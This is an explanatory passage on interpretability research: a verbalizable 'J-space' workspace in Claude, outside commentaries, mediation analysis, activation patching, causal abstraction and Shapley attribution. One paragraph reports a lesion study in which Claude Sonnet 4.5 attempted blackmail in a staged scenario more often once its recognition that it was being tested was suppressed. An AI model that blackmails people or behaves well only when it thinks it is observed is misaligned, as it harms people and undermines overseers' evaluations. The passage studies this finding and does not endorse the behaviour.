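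| It carries reasoning | Swap "spider" for "ant" in a question about the legs of the animal that spins webs | The answer changes from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70% of trials, and in 54% on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Many processes can use it | Swap one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question | The right new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength |
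| Routine processing bypasses it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model handles a Spanish passage | It names French as the language but still continues the passage in Spanish |

The most informative control split each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. In 90 two-step questions, swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which held most of the variation, succeeded in only 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers also held the J-space at its original values, so most of the outside part's effect had passed through the J-space.

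The lesion experiments gave similar results. Removing the ten strongest directions at every token, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge tests or judgements of sentiment. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the steps internally.

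Anthropic invited outside responses to its research and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). While the research was still under way, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache proposed a better lesion study, based on the exclusion test that psychologists use to separate deliberate control from automatic response. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from early workspace layers left naming almost intact, but the model failed to avoid the word about five times as often. Removing it from late layers made the model less likely to say the word in either case, which harms naming but not avoidance. Together, these results show a double dissociation between the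 two bands of layers. The study is a clear case of borrowing, because the source of the idea is documented and the procedure had to change from comparing people to comparing layers.

### Objections to the workspace claim

In a commentary in the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that the set forms one workspace. In the traditional theory, the workspace connects separate modules and sends them all the same information, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found such modules. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens selects directions for their influence on what the model says. A wide influence on the rest of the network could partly result from that selection, even if the directions had little else in common.

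Dehaene and Naccache call the work a landmark, but they list several differences from the brain. The brain keeps a thought active through loops of connections, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. The J-space also seemed to hold too much, with about 25 directions active at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspect this count is inflated, because several directions may represent different aspects of a single object or scene. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

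They mainly asked for evidence of ignition. In response, the Anthropic team blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activation tracked the blend smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the model it settled on one country or the other. The team's other measures put the start of the workspace at the same depth. One of them used CKA to find a block of similar layers, which would be weak evidence alone because a few extreme items can produce such blocks.

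Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping words had a weak effect on what the model reported. The multilingual tests worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the model is weaker or his team made mistakes. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so it is unclear whether Qwen was reasoning in steps. In Claude, the intermediate swap had taken effect earlier in the network, as stepwise reasoning predicts.

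Nanda also doubts the paper's interpretation of one of its most striking lesions. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail someone, and removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model then said explicitly that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The researchers concluded that recognising the test had been holding the behaviour back. Nanda's more mundane explanation is that the lesion stopped the model from writing certain words, which changed the reasoning that followed.

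Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory, but he would expect one even without the workspace theory of consciousness. Any network that computes (4 + 17) × 2 in steps has to keep the 21 somewhere, and a shared format is efficient if many later components need it. Most of the swapping results fit this simpler account just as well. The abrupt choice between two countries looks more specific to the workspace theory, but Janiak and colleagues had already found similarly sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models when they blended inputs.

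## Causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction

When researchers replaced a language model's Texas features with California ones, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Epidemiologists and computer scientists had worked out what this kind of replacement measures long before anyone tried it on a language model, but they were thinking of patients, on whom it is impossible.

### Direct and indirect effects

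A cause can affect an outcome by more than one route. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome.

Let x be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 if not. M(x) is the amount of aspirin that patient would take in each case, and Y(x, m) is the patient's outcome given x and an amount m of aspirin. Pearl defines three effects:

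- **Total effect** = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Give the drug and let the aspirin follow.
- **Natural direct effect** = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). Give the drug, but keep the aspirin at the amount the patient would have taken without it.
- **Natural indirect effect** = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Withhold the drug, but give the aspirin that the patient would have taken with it.

Natural effects differ from controlled effects, for which the researcher fixes one dose of aspirin for everybody. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and whom the drug helps only when combined with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because it is measured at the aspirin dose the patient would take without the drug, which is none, but its controlled direct effect at one tablet is not zero. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because no fixed dose of aspirin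 stops the drug from also acting directly.

The trouble is the mixed term Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a patient who is on the drug but takes the aspirin they would have taken off it. Once a patient has had the drug, nobody can observe how much aspirin they would have taken without it. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that even a randomised trial that gives each patient both treatments in turn cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. In each phase the patient takes the aspirin that goes with that phase, so the mixed condition never occurs. Researchers can estimate the averages only if they assume, roughly, that they have measured everything that influences both aspirin use and recovery.

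With a network, a researcher can create the mixed condition directly, using a method called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a base input and on a changed input, records the activations, then runs the base input again with one activation copied from the changed run. The resulting change in output is the natural indirect effect for that pair of inputs. The weights are the same in all three runs and the network keeps no memory of earlier runs, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that there are no hidden common causes. However, patching may put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

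### Why two ways of patching disagree

Suppose a network's output is x + 2m + xm, and a component m goes from 0 to 1 when x does. Setting x and m separately to 0 or 1 gives four possible runs.

| Run | x | m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Changed input, m held at its base value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base input, m copied from the changed run | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The total effect is 4, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 2. The remaining 1 comes from the term xm, which contributes only when x and m are both on. A linear network has no such term, so its direct and indirect effects always add up to the total.

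We can measure how much m matters in two ways. Patching m into the base run raises the output from 0 to 2, which is half of the total effect. Resetting m to 0 in the changed run lowers the output from 4 to 1, which is three quarters of the total. Both measurements are correct. They differ because x is off in the base run, so m acts alone, while x is on in the changed run, so removing m also removes the interaction.

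Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change takes m from 1 back to 0 while x stays at 1, so its indirect effect is −3, and 4 = 1 − (−3). The identity gives the exact total, but only by assigning the whole interaction to m. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a different rule for dividing the interaction.

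In other networks the two experiments disagree completely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this with logic gates. Suppose two components, a and b, both go from 0 to 1 between the base run and the changed run.

| Output | Effect of patching a into the base run | Loss from removing a from the changed run |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only if both are on | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if either is on | 1 | 0 |

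Only patching single components into the base run will miss a component when the network needs both it and another, and only removing single components will miss it when either one is enough. The second case resembles the small language model in which other attention heads took over after Wang and colleagues disabled the ones that normally gave the answer.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, describe their work as a first attempt to use mediation analysis to interpret language models. They take their definitions and the aspirin example from Pearl, and one of them, Daniel Nevo, is a statistician. They study sentences instead of patients, and they drop the assumptions Pearl needed to estimate effects from groups of people.

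They ran several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 on sentences such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They measured bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by that of the one that fits it. For "nurse", "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To get a component's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the component to the value it had for "man".

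The average total effect over 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 professions, was 112 for GPT-2 small and 225 for the largest model. It was 0.12 for a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias came from training. The total effect also correlated moderately, at 0.35 to 0.45, with people's ratings of how gendered each profession was.

For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring", fitting a stereotype about who "she" is, or "was screaming", going against it. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect passed through each head. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six of these were in layers 4 and 5. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from the effect of patching them all at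 once by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total effect, which is surprising in a nonlinear network.

Single positions in the activation, which Vig and colleagues call neurons, behaved very differently. In GPT-2 small, patching about 4% of them was enough to match the effect of patching them all. But their separate effects added up to only 4.0, against 112.3 for all of them together, so testing positions one at a time and adding up the results would have found less than 4% of the effect. Some of the gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If two positions each multiply the ratio by ten, patching them separately gives effects of 9 and 9, while patching both gives 99, even though neither position affects what the other does. Vig and colleagues report that their results held up under other measures of bias.

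As a next step, they suggested measuring the effects of particular paths, which Pearl had already defined. To isolate the path from x through z and w to the outcome, a researcher lets w respond to the changed z while everything off the path still receives base values. Pearl noted that some such effects cannot be estimated from data on people, even under assumptions strong enough for ordinary direct and indirect effects. In a network, a researcher can feed one component's changed output to a single later component and give the others the original. Wang and colleagues did this in 2022, calling it path patching, to work out which attention heads in GPT-2 small pass information to which others.

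### Causal tracing and the editing puzzle

Meng and colleagues (2022) used patching to look for where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, stores facts. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. Then they repeated the noisy run, restoring one activation at a time to its original value. They called the method causal tracing.

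Averaged over about a thousand facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the effect of the neuron layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that neuron layers in the middle of the model store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. To test this, they changed the weights of one such layer so that the model would state a false fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edit also worked on rephrased prompts and left most unrelated facts unchanged.

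In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact does not show where to change it, although the earlier successful edits had seemed to confirm the location. They compared tracing and editing, fact by fact, in a larger model, GPT-J. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. Knowing which layer had been edited predicted success well, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact barely improved the prediction. They also tried versions of the editing task designed to be closer to tracing. In the most favourable one, tracing explained about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

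The toy example shows how this can happen. We can bring its output from 4 to 0 by changing m and x, or by just subtracting 4 at the end. The second edit works even though it is made at a place that had no part in producing the 4. Tracing finds the parts that carry the information in normal operation, whereas editing tests where a change to the weights is enough to force a new answer. The editing experiment was therefore not a good test of the location, and Hase's result doesn't show that the location was wrong.

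Later work found weaknesses in both the tracing and the editing. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that corrupting the input with random noise can point to different components than replacing it with a matched prompt, such as the same sentence about a different landmark. They recommended the matched prompt because noise can push the network into states it does not normally enter. Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that edited models often failed to update facts that follow from the edited one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy.

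### Attribution patching

Patching is slow because each component needs its own run. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its neuron layers, so testing each of them at every token of a 15-token prompt takes 552,960 runs for a single pair of inputs. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (value in the changed run − value in the base run) × slope of the output with respect to that value

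The slope, or gradient, is how fast the output changes when the value changes slightly. One backward pass, the same procedure used to compute gradients in training, gives the slope for every component, so the whole estimate takes that pass and two ordinary runs.

In the toy example, the slope of the output with respect to m is 2 + x. In the base run, the slope is 2 and m changes by 1, so the estimate is 2. In the changed run, the slope is 3 and m changes by −1, so the estimate is −3. Both estimates are exact because the output is linear in m when x is fixed. The shortcut saves time, but the two ways of patching still give different answers.

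The gradient estimate can be badly wrong when the output does not change linearly. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens with match scores of 6 and 0, which gives the first a weight of 0.998. If patching lowers the first score to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of about −0.5. But at a score of 6 the weight is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimate is 0.0025 × −6, or −0.015, which makes an important score look nearly irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind reduced this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only from that point on. They also found that the method missed some components whose direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and nearly cancelled, because small errors in the slope swamped what remained. The method is safest as a first pass, followed by real patching of the components it ranks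 highest.

### Choosing the mediator

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) reorganises much of interpretability around the choice of which mediator to test, a choice that faster tests leave open. It defines the effect of a mediator z as the difference between the model's score on a normal run and its score when z is set to another value. That value may come from a different input, be an average over many inputs, or be zero. Patching and ablation are therefore the same measurement with different replacement values.

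The survey compares kinds of mediator by how finely they divide the network, whether all the information has to pass through them, and whether they are existing parts of the network or require another model to find. A layer's entire output is at one extreme. All the information passes through it, so patching it at every token reproduces the total effect but shows nothing about what happened inside the layer. Single neurons and attention heads are finer and easy to list. Sets of neurons are easy to define but impossible to search exhaustively, because an activation of 768 numbers has 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, more than 10²³¹.

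Researchers need a training step to find directions that span multiple neurons. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on patterns in the activations, so researchers still have to intervene on a direction it finds before they can call that direction a cause. Mueller and colleagues want new kinds of mediator beyond the mostly linear ones in current use.

They also distinguish causal from mechanistic interpretability. In the causality literature, a mechanism is a chain of causes leading to an effect, while interpretability researchers often use the word for any reverse-engineering of a network. On the stricter definition, understanding a network's algorithm means having a complete causal graph that explains how the network will behave on new inputs.

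### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about what a component computes, rather than only measuring how much the component matters. Its theory comes from causal inference, where Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Beckers and Halpern (2019) worked out when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a more detailed one. Geiger and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to neural networks, treating the network as the detailed model and a short algorithm as the summary.

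Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers guess that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. They choose a place in the network where they think S is stored. They run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 7, copy the activation at that place from the second run into the first, and look at the answer. This operation, called an interchange intervention, is the same as activation patching, except that the researchers use the hypothesized algorithm to predict the result. Setting S to 9 while c stays at 3 should give 12.

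If the place holds b + c instead, the result should be 1 + 12 = 13. If it holds the final answer, the result is 16, and if it holds nothing relevant, the answer stays at 6. Researchers repeat the experiment on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A perfect score doesn't prove that the network has done the first addition by that point, because a place that held 4 and 5 separately would also give 12. Causal abstraction allows this, since several states of the network may correspond to one value of S.

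Geiger and colleagues tested causal abstraction on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared networks with a logical algorithm that works through the words in stages. A network based on BERT matched parts of the algorithm, while a simpler network showed no such structure.

At first, researchers had to guess which neurons to exchange, and the method failed if the network stored S along a direction that cut across all of them. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction. For example, the activation (2, 1, 2) has a component of 2.8 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the activation from the other run has a component of 1.0 along that direction, the exchange subtracts 1.8 times the direction, which gives (0.92, 1, 0.56). Training adjusts the direction, but not the network's weights, so that the network's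 answer after each exchange matches the algorithm's as often as possible. For a variable that needs more than one dimension, the method learns several directions at right angles to one another.

Wu and colleagues (2023) applied a causal abstraction method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. The task was to say whether a price lay between two limits. The algorithm that best matched the model's computation had two yes-or-no variables: whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper limit. The match held when they changed irrelevant parts of the instructions.

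### Illusory directions

Distributed alignment search trains a direction to produce the right answer, so it may find one that works for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, (x, 0), and the network's final output is twice the second number plus x itself, which arrives by a separate route. The component outputs (1, 0) when x is 1 and (5, 0) when x is 5, and the final outputs are 1 and 5. The component affects neither answer, because the network doesn't use its first number and its second is always zero.

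Now suppose we exchange only the value along the direction (0.71, 0.71). This value is 0.71 for the base activation and 3.54 for the other. Adding the difference of 2.83 times the direction turns (1, 0) into (3, 2), and the final output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same answer that a true mediator would give. But the exchange used a difference in the first number, which the network ignores, to change the second number, which normally stays at 0. Patching the whole component gives (5, 0) and leaves the output at 1, so it is a warning sign when patching a part has a larger effect than patching the whole.

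Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 small, on the task Wang and colleagues had studied, and in models recalling facts. They also linked the illusion to the editing puzzle. An edit like Meng's can work by switching on an unused direction, which would explain why it succeeds in layers that play no part in recalling the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad. When a network spreads a variable over many neurons, even a sensible direction for it will usually include a part that later layers ignore, so the test can reject explanations that both sides would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides accept the arithmetic of the example, but they disagree about how often such cases arise and whether the test identifies them.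 Comparing the direction with the whole component takes one extra run, so it is worth doing whichever side is right.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues (2025) object to causal abstraction itself. Its definition does not require the map between the network and the algorithm to be linear. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can match any algorithm under fairly mild conditions.

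In the adding network, for example, as long as different inputs leave different activations, a powerful enough map can identify the activation that came from 1 + 2 + 3 and put S = 3 in a slot of its own. After the exchange puts 9 in that slot, the map translates the result back into an activation that makes the network answer 12. The map has done the addition, and the network may never have computed S. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on the task that Wang and colleagues had studied, even though the language models had random weights and could not do the task.

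One of them, Tiago Pimentel, had raised a similar objection to probes in 2020. Requiring a linear map rules out these tricks, but then the conclusion holds only if the network represents the variable linearly. More complicated maps can also capture variables stored along curves, but there is no principled limit on how complicated they may be. Mueller and colleagues, who hope for mediators beyond linear ones, face this problem.

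Philosophers know an older form of this problem. In 1990 John Searle remarked that, if any mapping is allowed, the wall behind him was running a word processor. A common reply is that a real implementation must also get right what would have happened under other conditions. Interchange interventions test this, but Sutter's maps still pass on the conditions tested. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) instead emphasise generalisation, so that a good match should predict the network's behaviour in cases not used to find it. That rules out a map that only memorises, but a powerful map can still learn to do the task on its own, as a powerful probe can. It is therefore also useful to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If a map scores just as well there, its success comes from its own flexibility.

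## Shapley values and attribution from game theory

In the toy network with output x + 2m + xm, changing x alone adds 1, changing m alone adds 2, and changing both adds 4. The extra 1 comes from the xm term, which depends on both inputs, so it can't be credited to either one alone. Economists had the same problem in dividing earnings among people who earn more together than separately.

### A rule for dividing a total

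In a cooperative game, every group of players, called a coalition, has a payoff. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for the value of each player, meaning how much of the total payoff to credit to them. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described this value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The players arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the payoff. A player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all possible orders.

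In the toy network, the players are x's direct path and the mediator m. A player is present when it has its changed value of 1 and absent when it has its base value of 0.

| Order of arrival | Added by x | Added by m |
|---|---|---|
| x, then m | 1 | 3 |
| m, then x | 2 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

For n players, with v(S) as the payoff of coalition S, player i's value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

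The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, i arrives first in a third of the orders, second in a third, and last in a third.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The players' values add up to the payoff of the whole group.
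- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Dummy.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's value is the sum of their values in the two games.

The toy game shows why only the Shapley value satisfies all the axioms. It is the sum of three simpler games: one pays 1 whenever x is present, one pays 2 whenever m is present, and one pays 1 only when both are. In the first two, the other player is a dummy, so x gets the whole 1 and m the whole 2. In the third, the players are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each 0.5. Additivity then requires totals of 1.5 for x and 2.5 for m. Any game is a sum of simple games like these, one for each coalition, so the argument holds in general.

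Direct and indirect effects predict the result of an experiment, whereas the Shapley value divides the total change of 4 in the output between two parts that interact. The share for m is 2.5, the average of the 2 gained by patching m in and the 3 lost by removing it. No single experiment on m changes the output by 2.5.

Averaging also avoids the blind spots that Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. Each of the two components has a Shapley value of 0.5, whether the output needs both or either one is enough. The drawback is that the values no longer show which kind of gate it is.

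### From players to inputs

Keinan and colleagues applied the Shapley value to parts of biological and artificial networks in 2004. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied it to a classifier's inputs. Earlier methods hid one input at a time and measured how the prediction changed. For the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so those methods give both values zero importance.

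Štrumbelj and Kononenko compared all subsets of known values instead. If both values are unknown, three of the four possibilities give 1, so the expected answer is 3/4. Learning the first value raises it to 1, and learning the second adds nothing. Each value therefore gets 1/4 when learned first and 0 when learned second, an average of 1/8. They defined these contributions by splitting every interaction equally among the inputs involved, and proved that the result is the Shapley value. They also adapted a sampling algorithm that Castro and colleagues had published for games.

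*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which explains a prediction as a starting value plus one term for each input. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods already had this form, and concluded that only Shapley values meet three requirements. The starting value and terms must add up to the prediction, and an absent input must get a term of zero. An input's term must also not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present. For a linear model with independent inputs, each term is the input's weight times the difference between its value and its average, so an input with a weight of 2 and a value 3 above average gets a term of 6.

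Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a gap in the proof. A rule that always adds the inputs in the same order also has the three properties. For a product of three inputs that are all 1, this rule gives all the credit to the last input, while the Shapley value gives each input a third. The proof therefore needs symmetry as an explicit requirement.

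Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is a continuous relative. It starts from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the real one:

credit for input i = (value − baseline value) × average slope of the output with respect to i along the line

In the toy example, the slope for x is 1 + m, which averages 1.5 as m goes from 0 to 1. The slope for m is 2 + x, which averages 2.5 as x goes from 0 to 1. These averages match the Shapley values.

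The averaging also corrects attribution patching's error on the attention head whose match score dropped from 6 to 0. Averaging the slopes at scores of 5, 3 and 1 and multiplying by the change in score, −6, gives −0.497, close to the true change.

*Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) provides the connection to game theory by extending the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of them individually significant. If each input is cut into many tiny steps and each step is a player, almost every random order of the players raises all the inputs at nearly the same rate, so the inputs follow a nearly straight line.

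The two methods can still give different attributions. For the cube of x₁ + x₂, with inputs 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the total to attribute is 216. Integrated gradients assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley value assigns 170 and 46.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan required that two networks computing the same function get the same credits, even if they are built differently. Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's fast version for neural networks, breaks this rule because it computes credits one piece of the network at a time. For a product of three inputs that are all 1, with a baseline of 0, it gives the inputs credits of ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies the last two first.

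### The cost of every coalition

Computing exact Shapley values requires the payoff of every coalition, and n players can form 2ⁿ coalitions. With the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small as players, this would take more than 10⁴³ runs of the model.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method draws a random order of the inputs and a random background example. It then runs the model with and without the input being scored, keeping the real values of inputs earlier in the order and taking the rest from the background example. The average difference over many draws approaches the Shapley value. The number of draws needed depends on the variance and the error allowed, not on the number of coalitions. For an output between 0 and 1, about 65,000 draws per input guarantee an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, even in the worst case. For 144 heads, at two runs per draw, that is about 19 million runs,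 which is slow but possible. Allowing an error of 0.05 would take a twenty-fifth as many.

The variance was much lower than the worst case, and about a thousand draws per input gave reasonable estimates. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop, but for one type of model with 279 inputs, a single explanation took more than an hour. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, needs fewer runs because it estimates all the credits at once. It fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for many coalitions, with the largest weights on coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full.

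Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley (2020) estimates how much each component inside a network contributes. To reduce the number of model runs, it concentrates sampling on neurons whose rank is still uncertain. Removing the 30 highest-ranked filters, each a group of neurons that detects one pattern across a whole image, nearly destroyed the accuracy of Google's image classifier Inception-v3. This is a useful check because the ranking predicted the result of an intervention.

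### What an absent input is

In a cooperative game, the other players still earn something when one is absent. But a credit model that takes income as an input cannot run without it, so the researcher has to choose a substitute, and that choice can completely change the Shapley values.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two inputs, x and y, and a model that ignores x and outputs y². In the data, (x, y) is almost always (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, so the average output is 2.5. The task is to explain the output of 25 for the very rare input (5, 5).

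| Meaning of "absent" | Credit for x | Credit for y |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by its value in a baseline, here (1, 1) | 0 | 24 |
| Replaced by its value in a random example from the data | 0 | 22.5 |
| Unknown, so the output is averaged over examples that match the known inputs | 11.25 | 11.25 |

The last row is the conditional version, which Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP. Only one example has x = 5, so knowing x is enough to predict 25, and x gets as much credit as y. That is reasonable for measuring what the value of x reveals about the prediction, but not for measuring what the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements. The model ignored seven of them, but the conditional version still gave those seven credit. An auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature.

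Replacing inputs with baseline values avoids this but can create unrealistic inputs. If the real house has one room and 30 square metres, and the baseline has eight rooms and 250 square metres, one mixture of the two has eight rooms in 30 square metres. A price model was probably not trained on any such house, but its output for that mixture still affects the credits. Integrated gradients would use only houses on the straight line between the two. For photographs, it uses darkened copies instead of patchworks of real and black pixels.

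Even careful authors can mix up definitions of the Shapley value. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit, 1, to the second input. Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for this case, but their definition sets absent inputs to zero, which gives 0.5 each. Their figures follow if an absent input is instead left out of the comparison, so that the minimum of 5 alone is 5.

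Every version satisfies Shapley's axioms for its own payoffs, so the axioms don't determine which version to use. For example, the dummy axiom gives zero credit to a player that adds nothing to v, but in the conditional version x adds to v even though the model doesn't use it. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms when inputs are continuous. Adding two more axioms, one about units and one about monotonic functions, leaves only the baseline version. Replacing the axiom about monotonic functions with a rule about proportional shares leaves only integrated gradients.

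### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether credits show how a model would respond to a changed input. For example, two loan models might take income as their only input, with a baseline income of 0 and an applicant whose income is 1. The first model's score equals the income. The second model's score rises by 3 for each unit of income up to 0.5, then falls by 1 for each unit. Both models give the baseline a score of 0 and the applicant a score of 1, so income gets a credit of 1 in both. But earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second.

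The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two ways a model might behave near an input, a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks, contains two models that behave in those ways but have identical credits. A test that uses only the credits to tell the two behaviors apart therefore cannot guarantee a better trade-off between hits and false alarms than guessing.

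This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and nudged the inputs to measure how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at finding which inputs the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods based on the slope near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

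Their alternative is to define the question and then test it directly. A researcher can find out whether a model responds to ten pixels of a watermark by changing the pixels many times and looking at the output. If there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, about 20,000 runs detect a response of more than 1% at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### Replies from the defenders

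People use credits to predict what a change would do, so the theorem tests them on a real use, even if they were not designed for it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The credit of 1 is still correct for both loan models as a measure of how far the applicant scores above the baseline.

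Another reply is to restrict the models. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends baseline Shapley values for language models that read financial text, using axioms based on domain knowledge. The main axiom is monotonicity: more of some input should never lower the output. A monotone model's output could not rise and then fall, as the second loan model's does. However, it is hard to know whether a particular language model is monotone.

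Sundararajan and Najmi treat the choice of baseline as an advantage because it lets a researcher choose which question to ask. For example, a rejected applicant cannot change their age, so an explanation meant to help them can use a baseline of the same age. The method then gives age no credit and attributes the whole difference in the model's output to things the applicant can change.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom to account for known causes. In the toy example, x acts before m, so a researcher might allow only the order in which x arrives first. The credits become 1 and 3, the same split as in Pearl's identity. This is sensible when the causal order is known, but that order comes from the researcher, not from game theory.

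### Uses on language models

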